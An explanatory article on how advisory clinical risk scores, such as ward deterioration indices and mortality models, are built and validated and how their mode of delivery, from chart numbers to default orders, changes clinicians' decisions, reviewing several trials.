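# How advisory clinical risk scores change medical decisions

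## What a prognostic score is and how it reaches the clinician

A prognostic score is a number, computed from patient data, that estimates the chance of a future outcome such as death within 30 days. Hospitals use these scores to identify ward patients who may soon need intensive care. Transplant services and insurers also use them to predict outcomes ranging from organ failure to length of stay. The scores are formally advisory, meaning that a clinician makes the decision and may disregard the score.

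A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with pneumonia is on a general ward, breathing 24 times a minute and needing extra oxygen. Her electronic health record shows a deterioration score of 66 out of 100 beside her name, up from 58 at midnight. Her doctor can move her to intensive care, order tests, check on her an hour sooner than planned, or do nothing, and no rule requires the doctor to look at the score. How much difference the score makes depends partly on its accuracy, but also a good deal on how it reaches the doctor.

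Such scores are now common in American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 69% used predictive AI, a category that included older statistical models as well as machine learning. On a separate question, 70% reported using AI tools to predict the course or risks of inpatients. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their record system. Epic, the market leader, held 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026). *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted Epic's ward score, the Epic Deterioration Index, since 2017.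 These figures don't show how many doctors look at the scores.

### From past records to one patient's risk

To build a score, developers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know and choose predictors, such as age or breathing rate. Software then finds the weight for each predictor that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. In logistic regression, a traditional method, the weighted predictors add up to a total, z, and a formula turns z into a risk between 0 and 1:

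z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the patient's values, the b's are the weights, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a model has z = −7.5 + 0.03 × age + 0.10 × breaths per minute, plus 0.9 if the patient is on oxygen. For the woman with pneumonia, z = −7.5 + 2.1 + 2.4 + 0.9 = −2.1, and her risk is 1 / (1 + 8.17), or about 11%. If her breathing slowed to 16 a minute, z would fall to −2.9 and the risk to about 5%.

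The Epic Deterioration Index works on the same principle with more inputs. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe it as an ordinal logistic regression, a variant of the formula for ordered outcomes. It uses 31 clinical measures to produce a new value from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It predicts a composite outcome of a call to the hospital's rapid response team, transfer to intensive care, cardiopulmonary arrest or death.

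Other ward scores are much simpler or much more complex. A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by adding up points by hand. eCART, a commercial product, uses gradient boosting, which combines a long series of small decision trees. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. eCART did best, but NEWS beat the Epic index. Only 14.5% of Epic readings at 54 or above preceded a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward within 24 hours, so a score of 66 does not mean a 66% chance of either.

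### What "accurate" means

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients deteriorated, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three did not, with predicted risks of 20%, 8% and 4%. Pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who did not gives six pairs. The patient who deteriorated had the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUC of 1. In the Yale comparison, the AUC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for the Epic index.

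The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged at 0.91, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer then appears to have a risk below 1%.

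This division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. If the predicted risks of 200 patients add up to 20, the expected number of events is 20. If 30 occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 in a later group of 894 women, so 23% more of them had cancer than predicted.

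A model can also be right on average but wrong for patients at low and high risk, and the calibration slope detects this. Analysts turn each predicted risk back into its z and fit a new logistic regression with that z as the only predictor. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time.

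Two models that rank patients about equally well can select very different numbers for treatment if one is badly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a validation of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. The AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who went by the AUC would choose NICE Framingham, which selects nearly twice as many men and ranks patients only negligibly better.

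A perfectly calibrated score can also have a modest AUC. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose outcomes followed their stated risks exactly, so calibration was perfect. The AUC was 0.67 when the risks clustered in a bell curve around the middle and 0.93 when most people had risks near 0 or 1. A modest AUC may therefore reflect a population of patients with similar risks more than a defect in the model.

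If a hospital wants the score to trigger a label, alert or action, it has to choose a threshold, the value at which this happens. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags at that threshold. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women. Of those flagged, 414 had cancer, and ADNEX missed another 20 women who had it. Sensitivity was thus 414/434, or 95%, and positive predictive value was 414/578, or 72%.

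That 72% is high largely because nearly half of the women had cancer. In the Yale hospitals, only 4.6% of stays included a deterioration. A score with ADNEX's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, applied to 1,000 such stays, would flag about 44 of the 46 patients who deteriorate and some 340 who do not, for a positive predictive value of 11%. When Edelson and colleagues set the six real ward scores to a comparable high-risk threshold, their positive predictive values ranged from 14.5% for the Epic index to 23.3% for eCART, so most alerts from each score were false alarms.

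Where should the threshold lie? Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice is medical and should follow from the harm of each kind of error. To operate extensively at a cancer risk of 10% is to accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. They recommend a measure called net benefit, which builds in that exchange rate:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

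where n is the number of patients and t the threshold. For ADNEX at 10% this comes to 0.44, against 0.43 for extensive surgery on everyone, so the model helps, though not by much. In practice hospitals also set thresholds by other considerations. Stanford Hospital took 65 on the Epic index because a validation study found that this value maximised positive predictive value and sensitivity, at 20%. At Duke Regional Hospital in North Carolina, the workload that its response nurses can carry is one of the stated criteria, according to the Duke Institute of Health Innovation (2026).

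Another limitation of net benefit for an advisory score is that it is calculated as if clinicians always act on the threshold. Whether they do depends partly on how they receive the score.

### The forms in which a score arrives

A score shown only as a number in the chart is purely advisory, because no one has to respond to it. The doctor may never open the page it is on, and ignoring it takes no effort and leaves no record.

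A category label replaces the number with a word or a colour. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021) describes a trial in which nurses and doctors see a red, yellow or green icon for each patient's risk of deterioration in a column of their patient list. They are still free to make their own decisions, but the icon is in a list they consult anyway, and it hides how close a patient is to the boundary between categories. Two patients with almost the same risk can therefore have different colours. If their care then differs because of the colour rather than the risk, researchers call this a label effect.

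Alerts differ in how hard they are to miss. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* (2022), which describes a system for anaesthetists in San Francisco, defines a passive alert as one that may not be readily visible, so that the user might have to scroll to find it. An interruptive alert stops the user from continuing in the record until they respond. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues built both kinds to give the same advice about a heart-failure drug. The interruptive alert appeared when the doctor entered an order, and the other appeared as an item in a sidebar. A doctor can ignore the sidebar without doing anything. The interruptive alert requires a response but leaves the treatment decision to the doctor, and a dismissal is recorded as an override. In *Risk Model–Guided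 Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), a randomised trial, the interruptive alert produced 18 times the rate of decisions to screen that the noninterruptive one did, though both used the same model.

Some hospitals send the score to a response team first. At Duke University Hospital, a charge nurse receives a page that a patient in a given bed "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours". The system updates its predictions every 20 minutes, but after each page it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, to limit alarm fatigue. At the sister hospital in Raleigh, the nurse who gets the page reads the chart and briefly examines the patient. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. Kaiser Permanente (2020), a large American health system, has nurses at another site review the alerts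 so that bedside staff are interrupted less often. Under these arrangements, it is the nurse who can dismiss the score. The doctor hears the opinion of a colleague, who in Raleigh has just examined the patient, and that is harder to dismiss than a number on a screen.

A default order takes effect unless the clinician opts out. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a system in which an algorithm selected patients with advanced cancer and a palliative care consultation was the default. Clinicians could opt out if they gave a justification. The clinician still makes the final decision, but someone who is busy or undecided ends up following the algorithm, whereas the same person would end up ignoring a number in the chart.

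Real systems often combine several forms. At Stanford, a score of 65 triggered an alert to both the nurse and the doctor, with instructions to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, although "no specific action was required". The study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), describes the intervention as having three parts: the model, the means of delivery and the team's workflow.

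### How researchers detect influence

Patients with high scores get more treatment than patients with low ones, but they are also sicker and would have got more treatment without the score. Comparing the year before a score's introduction with the year after mixes the score's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. To isolate the score's influence, researchers need similar patients who differ only in whether their clinicians received it.

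A randomised trial creates such groups at random. The CONCERN trial randomises hospital units, and on the control units the icon is always grey, even if a nurse adds the column by hand. Randomising units has an advantage over randomising patients, because a nurse who learns from the score what to watch for may apply that knowledge to all her patients.

Many hospitals find trials too costly or too difficult to run, but where a score has a cut-off, they can use regression discontinuity instead. This method compares cases just above and just below the cut-off, fits a line to the outcomes on each side, and takes the gap between the lines at the cut-off as the effect of crossing it. Its main assumption, according to Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025) in *The Regression Discontinuity Design in Medical Science*, is that patients just above and just below the cut-off have the same characteristics on average,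 both observed and unobserved. A Stanford patient whose score peaks at 64.8 should be much like one whose score peaks at 65.2, but only the second sets off the alert.

The assumption fails if people can manipulate the score. If a worried nurse kept retaking a patient's breathing rate until the total passed 65, for example, the patients above the threshold would differ from those below it in whatever had worried the nurse. Researchers cannot rule this out, but they can look for signs of it. Gallo and colleagues, who used 963 patients within seven points of the Stanford threshold, found no bunching of scores on either side and no jump in age or in other illnesses. They also found no significant jump in outcomes in data from before the launch, when the index ran but clinicians could not see it. With the alert in use, escalations of care were 10.4 percentage points lower at the threshold (95%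 confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). This estimate measures the combined effect of the model, the alert and the meeting, because all three started at 65.

The design has a "fuzzy" variant that suits advisory scores particularly well. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (2015) considers British general practitioners and a 20% risk threshold for prescribing statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The design would be "sharp" if every doctor followed the threshold, and it is "fuzzy" when some prescribe below it and some decline to prescribe above it. In the fuzzy case, the jump in prescribing at 20% measures how much the threshold influences doctors who are free to ignore it, and the change in cholesterol at the same point measures what the threshold does for patients. A score can change prescribing without changing cholesterol if the treatment it prompts does not work.

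Both estimates apply only to patients who score near the cut-off. A jump at 65 doesn't show how an alert affects care for a patient who scores 90, whose condition may be obvious to staff without it.

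## From a number on a screen to an automatic order

Researchers have tested prognostic scores that a doctor could easily ignore, and others that started a referral unless someone stopped it. On the whole, staff took the intended action more often when the hospital linked the score more closely to that action. This does not necessarily mean that patients did better. Most of the clear results concern process measures, which record what staff do, such as hold a conversation or order a consultation. An outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death or a change in quality of life. Transfer to intensive care is partly both, because it depends on how ill the patient becomes and on what a doctor decides.

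### A number without an instruction

In the loosest arrangement, the doctor sees a risk score but does not have to act on it. A randomised trial called MARS-ED tested this in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center+ in the Netherlands. Its score, the RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The doctor first assessed the patient completely. A researcher then asked whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, and asked the doctor to rate concern and severity from 1 to 10. For patients in the intervention group, the researcher then showed the doctor the score and the average risk for emergency patients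 of the same age and sex, and asked whether the doctor wanted to change the treatment plan. Doctors answered the same opening questions about control patients but did not see a score, which was almost the only difference between the groups.

The trial included 1,303 patients, 644 in the intervention group. Doctors changed the plan for one of the 644, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a news report for clinicians. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to about 0.9%. Van Dam and colleagues had calculated that 784 patients would be enough to detect a two-percentage-point difference in plan changes, so the trial would probably have detected an effect of that size. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

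The RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers to the three questions, so inaccuracy does not explain the result. The score was higher than doctors expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%. For roughly 170 patients, doctors learned that the risk was greater than they had thought, but they changed the plan for at most one of those patients.

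Timing is a likely reason, since the doctors had already settled on a preliminary plan when they saw the score. Another is that a risk of death within a month does not indicate any particular treatment. A high score might justify intensive care for one patient and a conversation about hospice for another, and a doctor who has already admitted a very sick patient may have nothing further to do. Doctors in a subgroup that the researchers asked gave the score a low rating for added value.

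The trial used a convenience sample from one hospital, and it measured the score's influence mainly by having a researcher ask doctors whether it had influenced them. A doctor might have said no and then acted on the score an hour later, although rates of admission and intensive care were similar, so there is no sign that this happened.

An American trial had tested a much fuller prognosis three decades earlier. It belonged to a project called SUPPORT, short for "Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments", and took place at five teaching hospitals. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) randomised doctors by specialty group. Doctors of 2,652 patients received prognostic reports and doctors of 2,152 did not. Each report gave the patient's chance of being alive on every day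 up to six months, the likely result of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and the chance of disability at two months. The survival estimates came from a model developed for the purpose, described in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995). To help doctors use the prognosis, a specially trained nurse met the patient, family and doctor several times to find out what the patient wanted and to encourage planning.

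An earlier observation phase with 4,301 patients showed plenty of room for improvement. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Prognosis was relevant to these patients, since 47% of everyone in the study died within six months.

The intervention nevertheless failed to improve any of its five targets. The adjusted ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15) for the incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders and 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) for days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to improving, with a ratio of 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49). Similar proportions of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, 40% with the intervention and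 37% without.

Critics offered many explanations for the failure of the SUPPORT intervention, which Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted into 11 categories in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*. Some critics thought that doctors ignored the nurses too readily, some that the intervention was too polite, and some that the reports presented their information badly. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the categories and judged that none was enough to explain the failure. Several of them had worked on SUPPORT, so their judgment was not independent.

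SUPPORT tested the reports and a nurse together, so it did not isolate the effect of a score. But a null result from a combination is easier to interpret than a positive one. Unless the reports and the nurse somehow worked against each other, neither had a large effect on these measures.

### A message about a particular patient

A message can also suggest what to do, which the Maastricht score did not. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 attending physicians at an academic medical centre. The 35 in the intervention group got an email and a page when a machine learning model rated one of their inpatients at high risk of death. The message recommended discussing advance care planning, meaning the care the patient would want if the illness worsened, and noting the discussion in the record. The 35 in the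 control group got no message.

The notified physicians documented a conversation for 34.7% of their 176 high-risk patients, and the control physicians for 19.6% of their 138. The odds ratio was 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.59), where 1 means no difference. When Ma and colleagues counted notes by any clinician, the rates were 52.8% and 42.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 1.31, 0.81 to 2.13).

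In the control group, 23.2% of patients had a note only from someone other than the randomised physician, compared with 18.1% in the intervention group. So perhaps a third of the 15-point gain consists of notes that a colleague would otherwise have written, though with 314 patients this estimate is very rough. Some of the rest could be better record-keeping, since the message included a request for a note as well as a conversation.

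Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania went further and reminded clinicians every week. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which aimed to increase "serious illness conversations", structured talks about a patient's understanding of the prognosis and priorities for care. Each Thursday, clinicians got an email that compared the number of conversations they had held in the past four weeks with their colleagues' numbers. It linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of death within 180 days, provided that risk was at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation. Clinicians received the text by default and could tick a box to stop it, but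 they still had to start the conversation themselves.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics start as controls and switch to the intervention in random order. It covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics over 20 weeks. In the control periods, clinicians held a documented conversation at only 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients, even though all of them had already trained in these conversations and for about a year had received weekly emails comparing their numbers with their colleagues'. In the intervention periods the rate was 15.2%, an adjusted difference of 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5).

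The increase lasted. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics to 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients. Conversation rates for high-risk patients were 13.5% with the intervention and 3.4% without. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72), well below the 4.5 from the raw figures. The gap is partly due to the stepped-wedge design, in which control periods come earlier than intervention periods, so the analysis has to separate the intervention's effect from any change over time. No clinic remained as a control after week 16.

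Conversations also increased among patients whom the algorithm did not flag, from 0.9% of encounters to 3.0%. Because there were so many of these patients, they accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations in the intervention periods. The text messages concerned only flagged patients, but the emails reported the number of conversations with any patient. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians became used to thinking about the risk of death in general. If so, the system changed clinicians' habits as well as their response to particular predictions.

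Guidelines treat chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life as a sign of poor care because it is unlikely to help. In the 2023 analysis, 7.5% of patients who died in the intervention group and 10.4% of those who died in the control group had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days (adjusted odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57).

This estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Only 24 control patients had such treatment, and the raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.7, so most of the apparent effect comes from the statistical adjustment. The patients flagged by the algorithm had the largest increase in conversations, but their treatment rates of 7.2% and 8.3% did not differ significantly (0.37, 0.13 to 1.04). The shares of patients who entered hospice, went to intensive care in their last month or died in hospital hardly differed between the groups.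 Manz and colleagues did not measure mood or quality of life, so it is unknown whether the conversations made patients feel better.

A later trial of 4,450 patients at the same cancer centre tested part of the package separately (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*). Every clinician received the text reminders about high-risk patients. The trial randomised clinical teams to receive weekly comparisons with their peers or no comparisons. It separately randomised patients to receive a short questionnaire meant to prepare them for the conversation or no questionnaire.

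Within six months, 11.2% of patients whose clinicians had only the reminders had a documented conversation. The rate was 11.5% when either peer comparison (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.41) or the questionnaire (0.99, 0.73 to 1.33) was added to the reminders. It was 14.1% when both were added, and the test for an extra effect of the combination was barely significant (1.55, 1.00 to 2.40). Neither palliative care referrals nor aggressive care near death differed significantly between the groups.

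Peer comparison alone seems to add little once clinicians have the list and the reminder. This makes the list and the reminder the likelier cause of the earlier increase, but Takvorian and colleagues had no group without reminders, so they could not measure the reminders' effect directly. Even with reminders, more than 80% of these high-risk patients had no documented conversation. Patients do not seem to have been the main obstacle, since 88% of the 1,166 who answered the questionnaire wanted to know "all the details" from their care team.

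### An order that goes ahead unless someone stops it

Parikh and colleagues tested a default palliative care referral at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help patients plan, often alongside cancer treatment. The trial randomised seven clinics to the default, where doctors did not have to start the referral themselves, and eight to usual care. It enrolled 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or advanced cancers of the digestive system other than colorectal cancer.

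The score in this trial was a weighted list of risk factors adapted from national palliative care guidelines rather than a mortality model. A patient with stage IV cancer qualified with a single point. Research staff checked each chart to confirm the score. The clinician then got a message explaining the referral and could opt out by replying with a reason. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient, introduced the service from a script and offered a visit.

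Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients (10.5%). Of the other 265 patients, 166 (62.6%) accepted the visit, so patients turned down the algorithm's referrals far more often than their doctors did. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at the default clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the control clinics (adjusted odds ratio 8.9, 95% confidence interval 5.5 to 14.6).

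It is hard to know how many doctors agreed with the referrals, because those who read the message and approved took no action, and neither did those who never opened it. When doctors opted out, the most common reason was that the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough. Yet the patients they removed did not differ meaningfully in their recorded characteristics from those they left in. Perhaps the doctors knew things about these patients that were not in the record.

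The default also affected treatment near death. Among patients who died within 24 weeks, 6 of 92 at the default clinics had cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 at the control clinics (adjusted odds ratio 0.3, 95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7). This difference is in the same direction as the Pennsylvania result, but it is based on only 20 patients who had the drugs in that period. Survival was the same in both groups.

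Patients reported no improvement in quality of life or in feeling heard and understood. About half of those who had answered the first survey did not complete one at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Parikh and colleagues also note that earlier trials, which did improve quality of life, often gave patients more palliative care visits. A referral system can get a patient to a first appointment, but the benefit may depend on later visits.

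Hospitals can also use a default order without a score. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, a stepped-wedge trial at 11 American hospitals. The order applied to patients aged 65 or older with advanced chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and clinicians could cancel it. The hospitals did not have to hire more palliative care staff. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

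Consultations rose from 16.6% of patients to 43.9% (adjusted odds ratio 5.17, 95% confidence interval 4.59 to 5.81) and took place about a day earlier. Parikh and colleagues happened to reach the same rate with a scoring algorithm and a nurse on the phone, but the patients were too different for a close comparison. The increase from 16.6% shows that a default can greatly increase referrals when patients are selected by diagnosis alone.

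Length of stay, the main outcome, did not change (difference in median −0.53%, 95% confidence interval −3.51% to 2.53%). The odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order rose by 40% (21% to 63%), and discharges to hospice also increased. In SUPPORT, an attempt to change do-not-resuscitate orders with prognostic reports and a nurse had failed. More of these orders is an improvement only if they match the patients' wishes, which a count of orders cannot show.

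### An alert that brings people to the bedside

Ward deterioration scores estimate the risk that a patient will get worse in the next few hours, and they usually prompt staff to reassess the patient. At Stanford, where an alert called the patient's own nurse and doctor to a meeting, the rate of escalation was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the alert threshold than among those just below it. Escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

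When Gallo and colleagues analysed the parts of this composite separately, none changed significantly. The estimate was −7.5 points for transfers to intensive care (95% confidence interval −16.7 to 1.6) and −4.1 for response team calls and arrests together (−11.3 to 3.1). Adding deaths to the composite reduced the effect to −7.0 points (−16.6 to 2.6). The main result also depends on which patients are included. The main analysis used those within seven points of the threshold on either side. With bands wider than nine points on either side, the interval included zero, although the estimate remained favourable at every width they tried.

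Fewer escalations are also not necessarily good for patients, because staff decide when to call the response team and when to move someone to intensive care. A nurse and a doctor who have just discussed a patient may see less need for a call, even if the patient is no better. Data on deaths would help to settle the matter, but the estimated effect was −0.4 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, which is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and serious harm.

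Kaiser Permanente's system in northern California, the Advance Alert Monitor, adds dedicated staff. Ward staff do not see its score. When a patient's predicted risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward within the next 12 hours reaches 8%, nurses at a remote site review the record. If they are concerned, they contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may then start a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. Response nurses are available around the clock and have no regular patients. At this threshold, the model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations.

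Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages from 2016. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold, 15,487 with the system running and 28,462 without it. They calculated the second group's scores afterwards from stored records. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), a difference of 3.8 percentage points. About 8% of ward patients reached the threshold, so this comes to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients. Admissions to intensive care also fell slightly.

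This is the only study here with a clear reduction in deaths, and it was not a randomised trial. The first three hospitals started in random order, but the order of the other 16 depended on practical and geographic considerations. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first launch. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for illness, hospital and changes over time, but these adjustments may be incomplete.

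How the system saved lives is also unclear. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. They could not record exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when, so they could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture had lowered mortality. Mortality barely changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence against this explanation. A general improvement in care should have helped those patients too, although one confined to the care of the sickest might not have.

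Escobar and colleagues also describe a smaller, randomised trial by Kollef and others of automated deterioration alerts. Patients whose alerts reached clinicians had shorter stays, but they were no less likely to die or go to intensive care. The trial was much too small to rule out an effect like Kaiser's. Still, its design was stronger than that of the Kaiser study, which is the best evidence that a ward score saves lives.

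### Whether the score, the prompt or the staff did the work

To measure the score's effect, researchers would have to keep the prompt and the staff the same and change only the score. MARS-ED comes closest, because both groups of doctors answered questions about their patients and only one group saw the score. Seeing the score had almost no effect. This result applies to a mortality score shown after the doctor has made a plan, and a score linked to an obvious treatment might have more effect.

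The effect of the prompt is easier to isolate. In the suicide screening trial described earlier, the interruptive alert led to far more decisions to screen than the noninterruptive one, although both used the same model. Courtright and colleagues changed the default without using a score or requiring extra staff, and consultations more than doubled. In both cases the increase must come from how the advice was delivered.

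Most of the other designs cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of what came with it. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, the intervention group got a prediction and a recommendation, and the control group got neither. A message about randomly chosen patients, or about everyone over a certain age, might have prompted as many notes. In Tennessee, the algorithm, the default and the nurse's phone call were introduced together. The nurse may matter a great deal, because she took over raising palliative care with the patient, which oncologists often put off. The Stanford estimate also covers the combined effect of the whole intervention. At Kaiser, each hospital got the model, the remote nurses, the response nurses and staff training as one programme.

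A score can still be necessary even if it persuades nobody. Kaiser's nurses could not review every patient every hour, so the model directs them to the patients most at risk. A fair test of this selection would compare patients selected by the score with patients selected by a simpler rule, such as one based on age and diagnosis, with the same prompt and staff for both groups. None of these trials did this. Parikh and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. Among patients who qualified, the default worked about equally well above and below a score of 3, raising palliative care visits from 9.5% to 44.9% in patients with higher scores and from 7.8% to 43.6% in the others.

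Hospitals that only buy a more accurate model should therefore expect little change in care, but attaching a default order to a mediocre model may change care a great deal, including for patients the model selected wrongly. In Tennessee, research staff checked each chart before the message went out, and both the doctor and the patient could then refuse. Those checks matter more as the default gets stronger, because fewer people have to agree with the score before care changes.

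The table sets out the trials and natural experiments by how the score reached the clinician. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | What the clinician received | Design and size | Change in care | Result for patients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED (ReachMD) | A mortality score, after making a plan | Randomised by patient; 1,303 patients, one hospital | Plan changed for 1 of 644 (0% to 0.9%) | 45 deaths in each group | Doctors reported their own changes of plan |
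| SUPPORT (Connors and colleagues) | Prognostic reports and a nurse's help | Randomised by specialty group; 4,804 patients, five hospitals | Do-not-resuscitate orders: ratio 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) | No improvement in pain or in days in intensive care before death | Reports and nurse came together |
| Ma and colleagues | An email and a page with a recommendation | Randomised by physician; 70 physicians, 314 patients | Notes by the notified physician: 34.7% v 19.6%, odds ratio 2.04 (1.16 to 3.59) | Main results concern notes only | Small; no significant change in notes by any clinician |
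| Manz and colleagues | Weekly emails, patient lists and text reminders | Stepped wedge; 14,607 patients, nine clinics | Conversations with high-risk patients: up 11.6 points (8.2 to 15.5) | Less cancer treatment near death at 40 weeks; hospice use and hospital deaths unchanged | Several nudges at once; no controls after week 16 |
| Takvorian and colleagues | Text reminders, with or without peer comparison and a patient questionnaire | Factorial randomised trial; 4,450 patients | 14.1% with both additions v 11.2% with reminders alone; interaction 1.55 (1.00 to 2.40) | No significant change in aggressive care near death | No group without reminders |
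| Parikh and colleagues | A default referral, then a nurse's call to the patient | Randomised by clinic; 562 patients, 15 clinics | Palliative care visits: 43.9% v 8.3%, odds ratio 8.9 (5.5 to 14.6) | No gain in quality of life; survival unchanged | Many missing surveys; default and nurse came together |
| Courtright and colleagues | A default order based on diagnosis, with no score | Stepped wedge; 24,065 patients, 11 hospitals | Consultations: 43.9% v 16.6%, odds ratio 5.17 (4.59 to 5.81) | Length of stay and hospital deaths unchanged | Shows the effect of a default, not of a score |
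| Gallo and colleagues | An alert and instructions to meet | Regression discontinuity; 963 patients near the threshold, one hospital | Escalations: down 10.4 points (0.8 to 20.1) | Deaths: −0.4 points (−6.4 to 5.6) | Applies only near a score of 65; sensitive to the width of the band |
| Escobar and colleagues | A call from a response nurse, after remote review | Staggered introduction, mostly not random; 43,949 hospital stays, 19 hospitals | No clear change in measured treatment | Deaths within 30 days: relative risk 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | Other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the result |

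## Labels and cut-offs in the use of donated kidneys

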